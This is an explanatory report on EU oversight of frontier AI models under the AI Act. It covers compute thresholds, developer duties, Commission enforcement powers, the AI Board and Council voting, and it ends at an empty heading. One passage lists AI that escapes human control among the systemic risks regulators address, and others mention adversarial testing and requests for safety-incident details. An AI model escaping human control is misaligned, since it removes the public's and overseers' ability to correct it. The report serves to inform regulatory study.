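# How EU Member States and Institutions Coordinate on Frontier AI Oversight

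## Frontier AI models and who oversees them in the EU

The European Union (EU) regulates the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models through one law, the AI Act, and one supervisor, the European Commission. The governments of the 27 member states help write the law, advise the Commission on how to apply it, and enforce other parts of it, chiefly the rules on AI products and services, but they do not supervise the models inside those products. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for model developers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

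Four EU institutions shape a law of this kind. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation and also enforces it in some fields, including this one. The Council of the European Union ("the Council"), made up of national ministers, and the directly elected European Parliament amend and adopt the Commission's proposals, and most laws need the agreement of both. The European Council is a separate body in which heads of state or government set the EU's political direction but do not pass laws. The latest amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, followed the usual procedure. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

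### Why models have their own rules

"Frontier AI model" is a policy term that EU law does not define. It means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label when a better one appears. Frontier AI oversight means public powers to obtain information on, evaluate, restrict or sanction such models and their developers. A state institute that tests models only with the developer's agreement has no oversight powers in this sense.

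Most of the AI Act instead follows the logic of product safety. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a scheme that sorts AI systems into risk tiers by intended use, bans some uses, and subjects others to conformity assessment, a check against legal requirements before the product reaches the market. An AI system here is a finished application, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The model is the trained component inside it that produces the text, image or score.

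That scheme fits a program with one job but works poorly for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use to assess. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them on to every system built on it, while no single application reveals them all. The paper gives the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the training data and safety tuning, but the material may appear wherever people use the model. An inspector who looks only at applications finds the same defect repeatedly and cannot fix it at its source. Lawmakers therefore added separate rules for models late in the negotiations, after a 2023 dispute between the largest member states and the Parliament.

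Schwab and colleagues found no developer headquartered in the EU that had, by 30 July 2026, trained a model above the compute threshold that California's law uses for frontier models. They treat France's Mistral AI as a boundary case that falls below it. The EU therefore mostly supervises companies based elsewhere. It can do so because the Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. According to The Next Web, providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

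### The legal category and the compute threshold

The nearest thing in EU law to a frontier model is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Such a model must first be general-purpose, meaning that it shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A rough indicator in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines is that the model was trained using at least 10^23 floating-point operations and can generate language, or images or video from text, according to the legal commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, and the total measures how much computing went into training.

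Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, a model belongs to the higher, systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. High impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, according to the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The standard therefore rises as the most advanced models improve. Since capabilities are hard to measure, a model is presumed to have high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total.

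A common approximation in machine learning shows where that line falls:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments on which it trains. The factor of six arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

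6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens stays below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The amount of training data also matters, since the 70-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

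The formula covers only the main training run, so its result is roughly a minimum. Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that open the Act, computation used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model also counts. A model just under the threshold after the main run may therefore end up over it.

A model that reaches the computing threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can contest this. Under Article 52 of the 2024 text archived in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. This process depends heavily on developers being honest, because the developer is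 often the only party that knows how much computing it used.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts. In either case, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the computation used, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. AGORA's copy of the annex also lists benchmark results and market reach. Under that annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

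This second route matters because compute is an imperfect proxy. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, and a threshold based on operations alone would miss such a model. If frontier training runs keep growing while the threshold stays the same, it will also capture models that are no longer at the frontier. Recital 111, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, provides for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with benchmarks. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a legal instrument that it adopts itself but that Parliament or the Council can block by objecting. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25 operations. California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, so the 405-billion-parameter model in the example would fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but outside California's definition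 of a frontier model.

### What developers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties. It must document the model, give information to the authorities and to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content. Providers of systemic-risk models have four more, which the online reference *EU AI Act* lists. They must

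- evaluate the model, which includes adversarial testing, that is, deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- secure the model against theft and intrusion.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names five large-scale risks: incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, offensive cyber operations, manipulation that harms people, and dangers to fundamental rights.

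The Act states these duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail, such as what counts as an adequate evaluation or a sufficient safeguard. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signing has a further advantage, since the Commission must take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission.

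Scholars disagree about how far such duties reach beyond Europe. According to Schwab and colleagues, Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is divisible: a company can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation for its European customers. Iradukunda (2025), whom they also cite, argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that signatories end up following the Code worldwide because making a different model for each market would cost too much. Iradukunda's argument looks stronger for the frontier models themselves, since a safeguard trained into a model is present wherever the model is sold, though much of what the Act requires is still documentation.

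The comparison with other jurisdictions is clearer. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that only 22 percent of the provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Their study is a working paper that counts written provisions, so it cannot show how well they work.

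### The Commission's enforcement powers

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's provisions on general-purpose models. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) places the Office within DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, and notes that it has no legal independence, though it has some discretion in its daily work. The Act gives most of the decisive powers to "the Commission", which entrusts their implementation to the Office. A fine on an American developer would therefore come from the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States.

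The Office has held technical compliance dialogues with developers since August 2025 and calls them its first tool of choice. It can use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

The mildest of these powers is the request for information. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documentation a developer must keep and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

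The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself instead of relying on the developer's word. It may do so when the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or in order to investigate systemic risks at EU level. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an application programming interface (which lets software query the model) or other technical means. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, before it begins.

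The Commission can also act on the model itself. It may request that a developer comply with its basic duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows mitigation measures only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Restriction, withdrawal and recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The powers are only months old, so nobody can say how the courts will read that difference. A developer can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission may then make them binding and close the matter.

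A developer that ignores one of these requests risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for developers with turnover above €500 million, so one with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer before it decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

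The Commission does not have to use these powers in order. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, says that refusing information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is each finable on its own. The Next Web also reports that earlier in 2026 the EU spent months seeking access to Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic, before the company agreed in June to share it. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse such access, which strengthens its bargaining position.

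It is uncertain how much the Commission will use these powers. As of late November 2026, its publicly known steps had not gone beyond gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on recent safety incidents, such as how many there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. The letter adds that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check them. Staffing is the obvious constraint on that capacity. A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually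 Have?*, judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for model supervision by 2030.

### National authorities, the AI Board and the Scientific Panel

National competent authorities, the bodies that each member state designates to apply the Act on its territory, supervise AI systems. They enforce the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules, such as the requirement that chatbots tell users they are dealing with a machine. From December 2027 they will also enforce the first of the delayed duties for high-risk systems. If a German firm sells software that ranks job applicants and runs on an American developer's model, the German authority supervises the software and the AI Office supervises the model. Where one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office generally supervises both. Since July 2026 it has also been responsible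 for AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses.

A national authority that suspects the problem lies in the model itself cannot open a case against the developer under these rules. It can ask the Commission to use its powers where this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own tasks, under Article 88 in the 2024 wording that *EU AI Act* reproduces. Some authorities had little capacity to make such requests. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus mention delays in setting up governance at national level, and in August 2026 the Commission was still reminding member states to designate their authorities properly and give them adequate resources.

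The AI Board represents governments collectively. It advises the Commission and coordinates the national authorities, and the AI Office acts as its secretariat. The Board's rights on frontier models are procedural. The AI Office must consult the Board before an evaluation and tell it what measures the Office takes, and the Commission passes on information about fines "as appropriate". The Board cannot order or veto an evaluation, or overturn a decision against a developer.

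Governments have somewhat more say over the rules of procedure. The Commission must adopt implementing acts on how evaluations and fining proceedings run. Under the examination procedure, a committee of member-state representatives votes on each draft by qualified majority (55% of member states representing 65% of the EU population). A qualified majority against the draft blocks its adoption, at least temporarily. Member states can therefore shape the general conditions for evaluations, but they do not vote on whether the Office evaluates a particular model.

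The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, it advises on model classification and evaluation methods and supports national authorities. Its strongest instrument is the qualified alert. According to RGPD's reprint of *Article 90*, the panel may send one to the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer if it substantiates the need. The Commission may act on an alert but is not required to. Panel members may carry out an evaluation if the Commission appoints them, but they cannot start one themselves.

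The division of powers as of November 2026 is as follows.

| Power | Who holds it | Role of other bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the AI Act | Parliament and Council | The Commission proposes |
| Change the 10^25 threshold | Commission | Parliament or Council may object |
| Designate a model below the threshold | Commission | The Scientific Panel may send a qualified alert |
| Request information from a model developer | Commission | The Scientific Panel may ask for a request; national authorities may ask the Commission to act |
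| Evaluate a model | AI Office | The Office consults the AI Board first; the Commission may appoint independent experts |
| Request mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Commission | The AI Office informs the AI Board |
| Fine a model developer | Commission | The Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine |
| Supervise AI systems | National competent authorities | The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also made the model, and those in very large platforms and search engines; the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions |

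## How the EU arrives at a common position

The 27 member state governments have to settle on a common position to amend the AI Act with Parliament or to decide what the EU should ask for abroad. A common position is a line that member states have agreed to follow, whether the agreement is legally or only politically binding. Before 2009, the EU treaties used the term for a particular kind of foreign-policy act. Officials and journalists now use it for anything from a regulation to a paragraph in a communiqué, and these differ considerably in who has to change their behaviour as a result.

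### Who a common position binds

Legislation is the most widely binding form of common position. The AI Act applies in all 27 member states, and would apply even in one whose minister had voted against it. A Council negotiating mandate has a much narrower effect. It is the text that the Council presidency (the member state that chairs most Council meetings for six months) may defend in talks with Parliament. It creates no duties for companies, and the Council can revise it. An authorisation to negotiate a treaty plays a similar role in talks with non-EU parties, setting out what the negotiator, usually the Commission, may discuss and aim for.

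European Council conclusions have no direct legal force, but the 27 leaders adopt them by consensus and the institutions usually act on them. In October 2024 the leaders called for work on the problems described in Enrico Letta's report on the single market and Mario Draghi's on competitiveness. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. In a restricted note to the member states' ambassadors, *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (Council of the EU, 2026), the Council's secretariat presents the proposal as a follow-up to the leaders' call.

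A joint statement commits only the governments that sign it. Governments can use a non-paper to test an idea, because it commits nobody, including the governments that wrote it. France, Germany and Italy used one in 2023 to set out their view of foundation models. Letters between leaders carry a little more weight but do not bind other governments either. Before the leaders' talks on AI in November 2026, Estonia and Finland wrote that Europe needed EU-level arrangements for serious AI incidents, according to Arab News' *EU leaders to hold first ever talks on AI in Dublin*.

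| Form | Who agrees to it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Parliament and the Council | Governments, companies and EU institutions, by law |
| Council negotiating mandate | Ambassadors or ministers | The presidency, in its talks with Parliament |
| Authorisation to negotiate a treaty | The Council | The negotiator, usually the Commission |
| European Council conclusions | The 27 leaders, by consensus | Governments and institutions, politically |
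| Joint statement | The governments that sign | The signatories, politically |
| Non-paper | Only its authors | Nobody |

### How a file moves through the Council

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose a law, but governments sometimes state their positions before it does. Germany submitted a position paper on 23 October 2025, almost four weeks before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, according to the German delegation's comments in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

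The proposal then goes to a working party chaired by the presidency, where officials from the 27 states go through it article by article. A handbook by the secretariat of the Council of the EU (2018) has no legal force but records how presidencies work. It describes the chair as an "honest broker" who must be neutral and suggest compromises. It also says that a compromise proposal inevitably involves political choices, and that each presidency sets its own priorities among the files. Even a neutral chair therefore has some power over what gets settled and when.

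Delegations also comment in writing. Under the working methods of the Council of the EU, those that want to change a text suggest specific wording, and those with identical positions write jointly where they can. One round of written comments on the Omnibus ran from 18 to 26 February 2026. Twenty-one states replied in a shared table, with their wording and comments beside the draft law. Germany called its views preliminary. Estonia was still working out its negotiating mandate and wrote under a parliamentary scrutiny reservation, meaning its parliament had yet to clear the position.

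Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Romania do not appear in the table. Cyprus held the presidency at the time. The other five may have agreed, lacked staff or preferred to speak in the meeting. These tables are therefore good evidence of what the governments that commented in writing wanted that week, but they reveal little about the others.

The presidency revises the compromise text in response to comments, and repeats this until the remaining objections are few or small. A single government can influence the law substantially this way. For example, Spain proposed that the Omnibus also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim with various cautions, while Finland objected that new bans would delay everything else. By mid-March, the Council's mandate included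 a ban.

The text next goes to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU. Coreper approves uncontroversial matters, known as "I" items, without discussion. On 25 February 2026 it approved a list of them before turning to the items for debate, according to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record, Permanent Representatives Committee* (2026). Coreper agreed the mandate for the Omnibus on 13 March, less than four months after the Commission's proposal.

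By default, ministers endorse a first mandate as a "general approach". The Council of the EU's *Legislative transparency approach* (2019) lets the presidency propose that Coreper endorse it instead if a decision by ministers might delay the law. The Council then publishes the mandate. In practice, officials do not distinguish between the two terms. The secretariat's note of April 2026 uses both "mandate" and "General Approach" for the text that Coreper had agreed in March.

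Parliament adopts its own mandate, then meets the Council and the Commission in three-way talks called trilogues. Officials keep a table with four columns for the Commission's proposal, Parliament's mandate, the Council's mandate and the draft agreement. A row turns green when Parliament and the Council provisionally agree on it and stays yellow while its wording depends on an open political question. The first trilogue on the Omnibus took place on 26 March 2026. By 17 April, technical meetings had settled most of the text, and the presidency went back to the ambassadors about five open topics.

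On each topic, the presidency asked whether delegations would be "flexible". For example, the Council's mandate gave states until 2 December 2027 to set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can test AI systems. Parliament wanted sandboxes sooner, so the presidency asked delegations for the earliest date they could accept. On the rules for products such as machinery and toys, it listed four options, ranging from its own compromise alone to that compromise plus moving some product laws out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The answers feed into a revised mandate for the next trilogue. The first mandate is a starting position, and the final law also reflects what governments gave up to get Parliament's agreement.

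After negotiators reach a deal, Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, checks the text, Parliament votes, and ministers adopt the law, often without discussing it again. Officials call something an "I/A" item when ambassadors and then ministers approve it without discussion. The secretariat proposed this procedure for the Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2025), which sets the population figures used in Council votes in 2026.

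### Qualified majority and the blocking minority

The Council can adopt most laws, including changes to the AI Act, by qualified majority. This requires votes in favour from at least 55% of member states, which means 15 of the 27, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. Those states must also represent at least 65% of the EU's population, based on figures that the Council updates every year.

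The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the figures for 2026. The EU has 452,162,974 people, and 65% of that is 293,905,933. States that together represent more than the remaining 158,257,041 people can therefore keep the others below the threshold. France, Germany and Italy are far above that number:

83,502,300 (Germany) + 68,635,943 (France) + 59,635,202 (Italy) = 211,773,445

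211,773,445 ÷ 452,162,974 ≈ 46.8%

Germany, France and Italy, the three most populous member states, cannot block a law in the Council on their own. The other 24 states represent only 53.2% of the EU's population, short of the 65% normally needed for a qualified majority. But a blocking minority must include at least four states, so the law still passes if all 24 vote for it.

This requirement is easy to meet in practice because the fourth state can be of any size. Malta, with 0.13% of the EU's population, would be enough. It could also abstain instead of voting no, since an abstention counts as a vote against.

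Germany and France cannot block a law by themselves. Together they hold 33.65% of the EU's population, about 6.1 million people short of a blocking minority, and they need at least two partners in any case. Denmark and Malta would be enough. Small states can also block a law if 13 of them refuse to support it, because a law needs the support of at least 15 states. The 13 smallest states have less than 10% of the EU's population.

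When the Council acts without a proposal from the Commission or from the High Representative, who heads the EU's foreign policy, it needs 72% of member states, or 20 of 27, still with 65% of the population. The treaty article on this reinforced majority, in the text on EUR-Lex, does not require a blocking minority to include at least four states. On that wording, France, Germany and Italy could together block such a decision without a fourth state.

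### Why governments seek consensus

Ministers and ambassadors often keep negotiating after they have the votes to pass a text because they want consensus, which means that no government objects strongly enough to insist on a vote. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, because where the treaties require unanimity, one government can block a decision indefinitely. A government that holds out against a consensus knows that the others could outvote it, so it has a reason to accept a partial concession.

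One reason to seek consensus is that outvoted governments must still apply the law. A government that resents a rule can be slow to fund and staff the national authority that enforces it. The same officials also negotiate later proposals, and the majority may then need the support of a country it outvoted.

Procedural rules also encourage broad agreement. As a rule, the Council can amend a Commission proposal against the Commission's will only by unanimity, so it has more freedom to rewrite a text when it is united. The digital archive CVCE describes the Ioannina mechanism, which helps opponents who fall short of a blocking minority. Since April 2017, states with at least 55% of the population or of the number of states needed for a blocking minority have been able to make the Council postpone a vote and look for a solution within a reasonable time. The population threshold is roughly 19.25%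 of the EU total. Germany, with 18.47%, falls just short of it alone but exceeds it with Denmark.

A narrow majority also makes it harder for the presidency to negotiate with Parliament. If the states behind a mandate represent 66% of the EU's population, the presidency loses its majority when Sweden or Portugal withdraws support over a concession. If all 27 states back the mandate, it can lose a few and still have a majority.

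Reaching consensus takes time. It also encourages wording vague enough for everybody to accept, which leaves the people who later apply the text to resolve the disagreement.

### How the AI Board works

Once a law applies, governments coordinate on it through the AI Board, whose legal role is advisory. Each member state sends one high-level representative and may name an alternate. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024), the European Data Protection Supervisor, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part as observers.

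Member states send representatives from different kinds of bodies. A European Commission (2024) participant list shows the economics ministry for Germany, the Direction générale des entreprises (the economy ministry's enterprise department) for France, the finance ministry for Finland, and both the Federal Chancellery and the University of Graz for Austria. A question about frontier models may therefore go to an industry official in Paris and a digital-government official in Copenhagen, which probably affects the answers.

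The AI Office strongly influences the Board's work, although it has no vote. It drafts the agenda in consultation with the chair, sends out the documents, normally a week ahead, and chairs the sub-groups where experts do the detailed work. When the Board set up a sub-group on transparency, for example, the AI Office (2025) asked each government for a technical expert and a substitute from its ministries. Member states can also add to the agenda, most effectively if three of them make a reasoned request.

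Under the 2024 rules, the Board should aim for consensus, which the chair may declare if no member objects. Any member can demand a formal vote, in which a simple majority of the members decides. Each state has one vote regardless of population, so France, Germany and Italy together have three of the 27 votes. In a written vote, the Board treats a missing reply as agreement.

On 24 March 2025, representatives on the AI Board adopted the agenda, a plan for joint communication about the Act and the terms of several new sub-groups, all by consensus, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025). After a briefing by the AI Office's safety team, members showed "keen interest" in working more closely on AI safety. Several also asked for longer deadlines and more consultation of member states.

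When staff of two Parliament committees asked for observer status, the Board postponed a decision for further analysis. Members also agreed that the minutes would record a country's position only if that country asked. Outsiders can therefore see that the Board reached consensus, but rarely which countries made concessions.

The Board has taken at least one position directly relevant to frontier models. The European Commission says that it and the Board confirmed in August 2025 that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was an adequate way for developers to show compliance with the Act. Much of the Board's other work concerns the parts of the Act that national authorities enforce.

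The tenth meeting, in Brussels on 18 November 2026, had a similar balance. Citing the Commission's summary, Uuk reports that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's Special Envoy for Industrial AI, presented his plans for getting industry to use AI. The Commission discussed scaling up European AI products for smaller companies and national test schemes for autonomous vehicles. Member states compared experiences with AI literacy, sandboxes, market surveillance and prohibited practices.

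The items at the Board's meeting closest to frontier models were a review of technological developments and a co-author's overview of a "Transformative AI Strategy for Europe". Uuk mentions no discussion of the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. The Board may have discussed them in confidence, but nothing public suggests that governments used the meeting to agree on a common position on them.

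The Board did agree that day on who should lead it. Its first rules rotated the chair every six months, from Hungary to Poland to Denmark, and required the Board to decide by 1 January 2026 how to select later chairs. Governments missed that deadline. *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they had yet to settle how long an elected chair should serve and how often the Board could renew the term. Three weeks later, *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the plan to elect a chair had stalled.

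The chair continued to rotate, with Cyprus holding it at the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026) and Ireland in November. Part of the difficulty is that adopting the Board's rules of procedure requires a two-thirds majority, or 18 states, according to the text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The new rules provide for an elected chair with a two-year term, and the Board expects to meet under them for the first time in early March 2027. The term spans four Council presidencies, which gives the chair time to follow slow matters, such as evaluation methods, that a six-month chair has to hand over unfinished. However, the Board's link to the Council will be looser, since the country that leads the Board will usually no longer be the one that chairs negotiations on the AI Act.

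### Treaties, foreign policy and sincere cooperation

How governments reach a common position towards the rest of the world depends on the subject and on whether the result will legally bind the EU. For treaties, Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) sets out the procedure. The Commission recommends that the EU open negotiations, or the High Representative does so if the treaty is mainly about foreign and security policy. The Council authorises the talks and names the negotiator. It can also issue instructions, known as negotiating directives, and appoint a committee of member-state officials whom the negotiator must consult. When the text is ready, the Council decides whether the EU signs it and, later, whether the EU concludes it, which makes it binding.

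The Council normally takes these decisions by qualified majority. It needs unanimity if the treaty covers a field in which the EU's internal decisions also require unanimity. Parliament must consent to treaties in fields where it passes laws jointly with the Council, and AI regulation is such a field, because the AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate the internal market. A treaty on safety tests for commercial AI models would thus probably need a qualified majority and Parliament's consent. The EU has already used Article 218 for AI. The Council authorised negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention in November 2022, and the Commission signed it for the EU in September 2024. (The Council of Europe is a separate human rights organisation with 46 members.)

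The Council decides foreign and security policy by unanimity, with narrow exceptions, so any member state can block a decision, whatever its size. A government that dislikes a decision but does not want to block it can abstain and declare that it will not apply the decision, while accepting that it commits the EU. The decision fails if at least a third of the states, with at least a third of the EU's population, abstain in this way. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains each state's responsibility. A proposal to exchange intelligence about attacks by AI systems could therefore need the consent of every government involved, while one to exchange test results on the same models might not.

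Much of the diplomacy on frontier AI produces declarations that are not legally binding. The Commission cannot sign these for the EU on its own authority. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Council had not approved the text.

Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires member states to cooperate sincerely with the EU by helping it carry out its tasks and refraining from anything that could jeopardise its objectives. The Court applied this duty broadly in *Commission v Sweden* (2010). In 2005, Sweden had proposed on its own that an international treaty on pollutants should cover the industrial chemical PFOS, while member states were still working out in the Council which substances to propose together. Sweden argued that no common position existed, but the Court found that the states had a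 common strategy and that Sweden had broken its duty by departing from it.

A member state could face the same charge if it proposed its own rules on frontier models in a treaty body after the Council had begun to agree on a joint position. It is much less certain that the duty would stop a government from signing a non-binding AI declaration on its own, because the Swedish proposal could have led to a rule that bound the whole EU.

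### Similar statements without a text

In Commission v Sweden (C-246/07), the Court of Justice held that a common position need not take any specific form. If all 27 ministers told reporters roughly the same thing about frontier AI at a meeting but adopted no text, the lack of a document would not settle whether they had a common position.

The Court did require, however, that one can establish what the position contains, and the arrival statements do not meet that requirement. At the leaders' informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November 2026, for example, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of industrial AI made in Europe, the Irish prime minister Micheál Martin of the balance between regulation and innovation, and Parliament's president Roberta Metsola of funding for European companies, according to News' *European leaders gather for informal meeting, with AI, Ukraine high on agenda*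 (2026). These remarks are all consistent with a general view that Europe should be confident about AI, but the Commission could not determine from them whether to fine a developer that withholds a model. The leaders agreed only to return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

Identical statements from all 27 ministers would not amount to a common position. Each minister would have announced a national view without promising the others to stick to it, so a minister who changed course a week later would break no agreement. The presidency also could not use those statements as the basis for writing to Parliament in the Council's name, because a letter that expresses a Council position requires the agreement of the Council or Coreper, according to the presidency handbook.

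Similar statements by ministers on their way into a meeting, including the one on 1 December 2026, therefore do not amount to a common position. They are evidence that the governments' preferences are close, which makes an agreement easier to reach. To turn the shared line into a common position, though only a political one, the chair would only need to sum it up at the end of the meeting, ask whether anyone objected and have the result minuted.

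## National interests and the 2023 dispute over foundation models

National interest is the usual explanation for why governments disagree. On frontier AI, the best-documented test of that explanation is a dispute from late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on foundation models in the AI Act. "Foundation model" was then the usual name for a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, which the final law calls a general-purpose AI model.

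### What counts as a national interest

A national interest is what a government expects to gain or lose, materially or politically, from a policy. Inferring that interest from the government's position explains nothing, because every government then acts in its interest by definition. Testing whether interests explain positions requires separate evidence of the interest, such as which companies a country has, who invested in them and what a rule would cost them. It also requires a prediction that could turn out wrong. For example, if a government opposes a rule to protect a company, governments without such a company should oppose it less, and the first government should drop its opposition once the rule no longer hurts the company.

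Industrial interests are the gains and losses of a country's companies, workers and investors. They include the interests of companies that use AI models, which are often overlooked even though far more companies use models than build them. Users may want different rules from developers. For example, a German machine builder that puts an American model into its products benefits if the law requires the developer to document that model. If the law regulates only the finished product, the machine builder is responsible for a component it cannot inspect.

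A state has a security interest in protecting itself against attack and in having access to technology it depends on. This interest can favour strict oversight, which lets a government learn what the models can do, or light rules, which may help a domestic developer catch up.

Governments also have bargaining interests, which come from the negotiation itself. A government may hold out on one article to win a concession on another, or back a partner now in return for support later. Governments seldom announce these interests, so outsiders can rarely observe them directly. This makes it tempting to cite them whenever the other explanations fail.

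### Liberal intergovernmentalism

The best-known theory of how national interests shape the EU is liberal intergovernmentalism. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik set it out most fully in *The Choice for Europe* (1998) to explain the major treaties from the 1950s to the 1990s. In his account, domestic groups, above all producers, press their government, which turns their demands into a national preference. Governments then bargain with each other. Those that need an agreement least get the best terms, because the others have to make concessions to keep them in. Finally, governments give powers to EU institutions so that none of them can quietly go back on the bargain.

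For foundation models, the theory predicts that developers lobby their national governments, that the governments with the most to lose demand weaker rules, and that the largest of these mostly get their way. It also suggests why governments might put a central body in charge of enforcement. A French supervisor could be lenient with a French developer, and the other governments would have no simple way to stop it.

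The theory fits the AI Act imperfectly. Moravcsik wrote mainly about treaties, which the European Parliament could not veto, whereas the AI Act needed its agreement. He also expected producers to dominate when the economic stakes were large and reasonably clear, but in 2023 nobody knew what duties on foundation models would cost, or which European companies would still be building such models two years later.

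### From the Council's mandate to the non-paper

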